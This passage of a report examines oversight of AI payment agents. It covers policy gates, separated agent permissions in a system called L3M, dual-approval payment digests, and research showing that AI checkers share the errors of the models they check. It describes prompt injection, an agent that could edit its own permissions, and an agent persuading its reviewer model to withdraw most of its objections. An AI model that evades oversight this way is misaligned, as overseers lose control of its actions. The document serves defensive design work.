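F is the fingerprint. The first two conditions enforce the model certification, and the third authorizes the action. If the certifier withdraws the certificate, the agent loses its permission at the next check, much as a base station cannot register with the spectrum access system if its FCC ID is invalid.

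The policy may change too. Zhu and Wang propose tying intent certificates to particular versions of the policy and the tool list, although their prototype does not yet do so.

Under Erik P's proposal, a gate that cannot check an agent's credential would refuse payments and other irreversible actions, but it could rely on a recent approval for minor actions that are easy to reverse. A robot in this situation could no longer make dangerous movements, but its sensors and communications would keep running.

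If another company hosts the model, the invoice agent's owner may see only the model's name, which could stay the same after an update. The fingerprint then depends on the provider supplying a reliable version identifier. A very strict fingerprint could stop all payments when someone corrects a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions.

Even a perfect fingerprint does not cover everything that affects an agent's behaviour. A prompt injection, for example, can redirect an agent without changing its model, tools or settings, so the gate still has to check the payment itself.

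### Who reviews the policies

Saltzer and Schroeder defined certifying as checking the accuracy, correctness and completeness of a protection mechanism. A policy gate needs this certification because an error in one rule can affect every action the rule covers. Reviewers have to examine the gate's software, its rules, the facts it relies on and any ways to bypass it.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended keeping protection software small enough for people to inspect line by line, because ordinary use seldom reveals security flaws. A gate with fixed rules can come close to this. Reviewers can also test it on requests with known correct answers. *From Intent to Execution Grant* reports that 34 fixed cases and 15 further checks all gave the expected result, but it does not treat this as proof that the software is ready for real use. Nobody can inspect the AI part of Beyond Zero line by line, so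 Google would have to measure its error rates and retest it after each change of model, just as for an agent.

The rules are difficult to review because they translate a company's intentions into code. A finance manager may want the agent to pay only established suppliers, and an engineer may define that as suppliers who have been on the list for 30 days. A thief could then add a fake supplier and wait a month. Zhou and Zhang note that automatically generated rules depend on the same kind of translation. The manager and the engineer should review the rules together, using examples of payments the gate would allow and refuse. The agent should not be able to edit the rules, for the same reason that Clark and Wilson did not let people run procedures they had certified.

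Silverlock keeps policy owners responsible for their templates. Software compares the templates with records of agents' actions. It may propose removing a permission that many successful runs never used, or adding one if repeated refusals caused work to fail. A person decides whether to make each change, which applies only to future runs. Silverlock warns that an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine, and that an unused permission may be needed in a rare emergency.

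Before enforcing a new policy, a company can run it in what Zhu and Wang call shadow mode, in which the gate records its decisions but does not block anything. The records can show which rules would stop ordinary work. The old controls have to stay in place during this period because shadow mode provides no protection.

Reviews based mainly on failed work will tend to make policies more permissive, because suppliers complain about wrongly refused payments, while wrongly allowed ones may go unnoticed. Removing unused permissions helps, but it misses permissions that agents regularly misuse. To find those, the company needs to investigate a random sample of the payments the gate allowed, including those nobody complained about.

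## Splitting duties between AI agents

Investigating a sample of payments takes staff time, so a company may prefer to have a second AI agent approve each payment before it is sent. One agent reads the invoice and proposes a payment, and the other accepts or refuses it. This resembles the separation of duties in Clark and Wilson's 1987 rules, under which fraud would require a conspiracy. But two agents can let a bad payment through without conspiring if both misread the invoice in the same way.

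### How two agents can differ

| | Two employees | Two agents that run the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Role | One prepares the payment and the other approves it | The same division, set by different instructions |
| Credentials | Separate logins with separate powers | Separate, if the company sets them up that way |
| Information | The approver may know the supplier or have other records | Often the same invoice and the same email |
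| Incentives | The approver may lose their job for passing a fraud | The same training, and no job to lose |
| Errors | Different experience, with some shared habits | Largely the same weaknesses |

A company can give two agents different roles and credentials in an afternoon. This protects the company when only one agent fails, such as when someone steals that agent's login. It protects much less against a prompt injection that both agents read, because text that fools one copy of a model will probably fool another.

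### Separate powers in L3M

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon software that runs teams of agents and strictly separates their powers. Whoever can write an effect, such as code that will later run, may not authorize it. A process that can read private data may not also send data out.

For example, L3M splits duties over Makefiles, which list the commands for building a program. An agent may edit a Makefile, but only a person can approve it. On approval, L3M computes a digest of the bytes in the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls, and stores the digest where no agent can change it. L3M runs the Makefile only while the digest matches, so changing a single character cancels the approval. The model also cannot add arguments to the command. The approval therefore covers the instructions behind a command like `make clean`, not just its name, but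 the person still has to read and understand those instructions.

L3M can also divide work between agents. A builder agent writes and compiles a program but cannot run the result, and a runner agent runs it but cannot change it. If a prompt injection takes over the builder, any harmful program it writes does not run until another party gives it to the runner. Compiling can execute code, so the builder needs a sandbox too.

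Another arrangement keeps untrusted text away from the agent that can act. A small program gives a web page to a temporary agent with no permissions and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" in reply. A company could have such an agent read a supplier's email and report whether it asks for a change of bank account. Malicious instructions in the email could make the answer wrong, but they could not reach the payment agent.

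These arrangements work even if every agent runs the same model, because they limit what each agent can do and do not rely on one agent noticing another's mistake.

### What L3M's proofs cover

L3M is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Eisenach and colleagues proved several properties of the checks in the running code:

- No agent can grant permissions to itself.
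- When an agent creates another agent, the new agent's permissions cannot exceed its creator's.
- Under the default settings, L3M always sends a tool call for review if nobody can undo its effects and no permission limits its reach in advance.

The proofs about permissions cover only the records that agents can write, so a person can still grant an agent more permissions. The proofs also assume that Lean, the Linux operating system and a small amount of other code work correctly. Eisenach and colleagues argue, but have not proved, that the separate checks together make the system secure. An agent with the broadest permission can use an unrestricted command line, from which it could edit its own permissions, leaving the review as the only remaining check.

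In that review, a second model with no tools reads the proposed call and the agent's reason for it, and judges whether the call is safe. The reviewer is a smaller model by default, or the agent's own model if no smaller one is configured. If the reviewer objects, the agent can choose another method, give up or defend the call. A person decides only if the two still disagree. Eisenach and colleagues treat the review as an additional defence and rely on the permissions to set firm limits.

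The test used 37 tasks, with Claude Opus 5 as the agent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer of shell commands. The reviewer accepted about two-thirds of the commands immediately. When it objected and the agent defended the command, the reviewer withdrew its objection about nine times in ten. The agent may have cleared up real misunderstandings, or it may have talked the reviewer out of sound objections. The test cannot distinguish these because it measured cost and task success, not how many dangerous commands the reviewer caught. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from Claude Code's classifier to prevent the agent from talking it out of sound objections.

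### One approval for one payment

If two parties approve a payment, they have to approve the same one. Europe's dynamic linking rules tie the customer's approval to the amount and payee. *Provable Authority*, a design paper from the payments company ChainIT, describes a digest that also covers the payer, both accounts, the currency, the payment method, the fees, the invoice and the period in which the payment is valid.

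In its example, a finance director named Jane wants to send a supplier 60,000 dollars, and company policy requires another approver above 25,000. The payment proceeds as follows:

1. Software writes out the instruction that the bank will receive and computes its digest.
2. It reserves 60,000 dollars of the spending limit, so that no other payment can use the same capacity.
3. Jane and the other approver each approve that digest.
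4. The software rechecks the policy and confirms that nobody has withdrawn either person's authority. It then issues a credential for this one payment, which lasts seconds or minutes.
5. Software at the bank connection recomputes the digest from the instruction it is about to send. If the digests match, it uses up the credential and sends the payment.

If a thief changes the supplier's account after Jane approves, both people have to approve again. Nobody can reuse the credential to pay twice. If the connection fails when the payment may have already gone out, the software has to find out whether it did before trying again. An approval for a batch counts only if it covers each payment, which is stricter than the European rule that a code match the total and the list of payees.

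In this design, people give these approvals. A company that replaced the other approver with an AI could still prove that both had approved the same payment, but not that either had a good reason for approving it. ChainIT lists deceived approvers and collusion among the risks that remain, and it reports no test results.

### Evidence of shared errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

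That 60% measures how similar two models' errors are when both fail, not how often a checker fails when the first model does. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring the latter by using some models to grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too.

Adding more checkers helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

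n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The nine models' errors were correlated (ρ = 0.39), so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In a larger comparison, leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

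### The effect on an approval system

Suppose the invoice agent's model gets one payment in 1,000 wrong. The checker misses 10% of errors in a general test but 60% of the errors this model makes.

expected failure rate if errors are independent: 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0001

actual failure rate: 0.001 × 0.60 = 0.0006

The actual rate is six times the expected one. If the agent makes 10,000 payments a month, six wrong payments get through instead of one.

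The 60% is an assumption, but the results of Hossain and colleagues make it plausible. If two judges have the same error rate *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that one errs when the other does is p + ρ(1 − p). With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, that is 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 60%. However, the judges in their study answered the same question separately and did not check each other's work.

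*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a more direct test, using questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those odds ratios, a checker that accepts 10% of other models' errors would accept about 20% to 49% of its own. The failure rate would then be two to five times the expected rate, so six times the expected rate is a severe but plausible case.

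Repeating the check may barely help. Suppose the checker never notices half of the model's errors and catches each of the others 80% of the time. It then misses 60% of all errors (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). After a second check by the same model, 52% remain, and after a third, 50.4%. If each check independently missed 60% of errors, only about 22% would remain after three. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives the general formula. If α is the chance that the checker accepts a particular error, the share of errors that survives *k* checks is the average of αᵏ over all the model's errors. Each check tends to remove the errors that are easy to notice and leave the difficult ones, so the surviving share can never fall below the share that the checker never notices.

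Han concludes that a company should test a checker on errors made by the model it will check, and should add a different kind of check rather than another of the same kind.

### A model from another developer

Using another developer's model reduces shared errors somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to validate product data for online shops, found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. Using another developer's model also reduces favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four model families preferred answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

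*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models reviewed 30 documents and programs containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another company's leading model raised this to 56.7%. But this combination did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than its independence. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the model that wrote the material.

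Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap in errors between leading models and weaker ones that anyone can download, with a correlation of only 0.07, but the weaker models were wrong about a third of the time. Based on the reported averages, a weaker model checking a leading one would still miss roughly 43% of the leading model's errors and object to about a third of its correct decisions. At that rate, a company that makes 10,000 payments a month would get more than 3,000 false alarms.

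### Different information and fixed rules

A company can also vary what the reviewer sees. In Song's experiment, starting a new conversation to hide how the author reached its answer made no clear difference. Withholding the original request from another company's model had no consistent effect either. Han cites a more encouraging result: 14 models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when they were presented as outside material.

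For payments, it probably matters more that the approver has different evidence from the proposing agent. An approver that never sees the supplier's email can't be manipulated by an injection in it. But if it sees only the proposing agent's summary, it can't tell whether that agent misread the email, so it needs the purchase order, the delivery record and the bank account on file.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, turns this into a rule for information that an agent stores and later acts on. If an untrusted source supplied the payee, the agent may pay only if two independent trusted sources confirm it, such as a company registry and the bank, or if the user gives a single-use approval for that exact payment. Two copies of the same web page do not count as independent sources. The protection depends on software correctly recording where each piece of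 information came from. If an employee copied a thief's account number into the registry, the software could wrongly count the registry as independent confirmation.

Fixed rules can make these comparisons without a language model's reading errors, but they can still contain the same misunderstanding of what the company wants. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used coding agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote the same program. The agents wrote 48 versions in three programming languages, using models from several developers. In a million tests, two or more versions failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Similarly, if a payment policy does not say whether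 a 5,000-euro limit includes tax, the agent, its checker and the author of a fixed rule may all make the same wrong guess.

### When an imperfect checker is worth having

Imperfect checks can still prevent many failures. When Ron and colleagues combined their programs in groups of three and used the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the groups had no failures. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they did better than any single judge. Kohli's panel, by contrast, did about as well as its best member or worse, so a company cannot assume that a panel will beat its best model.

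In the invoice example, the checker that misses 60% of errors still stops four of the ten wrong payments each month. This prevents losses of 320,000 euros if each payment would have cost 80,000 euros, but only 200 euros if each would have cost 50. The smaller saving may not pay for handling the checker's false alarms, which would number about 40 a month at the rate Anthropic measured for its classifier in March. Checking also takes time and computation. In the L3M tests, each review took a median of 8.6 seconds, and reviews increased the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) per task by about 50%.

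The checker can do harm if the company believes the independent estimate. A manager who expects one wrong payment a month may raise the spending limit or stop balancing accounts with suppliers, and the company could then lose more than the checker saves.

### Random review by people

People can find errors that both models miss, but random sampling finds them slowly when they are rare. If six in 10,000 payments are wrong, a reviewer who examines 100 at random each month will find none in about 94% of months. Reviewing more of the large payments would find costly errors sooner.

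The company can measure the checker with less work by collecting mistakes that the invoice model has already made and counting how many the checker catches. Thirty mistakes would be enough to distinguish the two miss rates in the example, since the checker would miss about three at 10% and about 18 at 60%. This sample leaves out mistakes that nobody has noticed, such as payments to a fictitious supplier, so the company still needs some random review.

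Kohli's data give some reason to use people as reviewers. Ten human answers were worth four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the answers from nine models, although Kohli estimated this from pooled answers rather than by following individuals. But Anthropic's test of permission prompts showed that people who have to approve many requests can do much worse than a model. Human reviewers therefore need few enough cases to investigate each one properly, and they need evidence that neither agent supplied.
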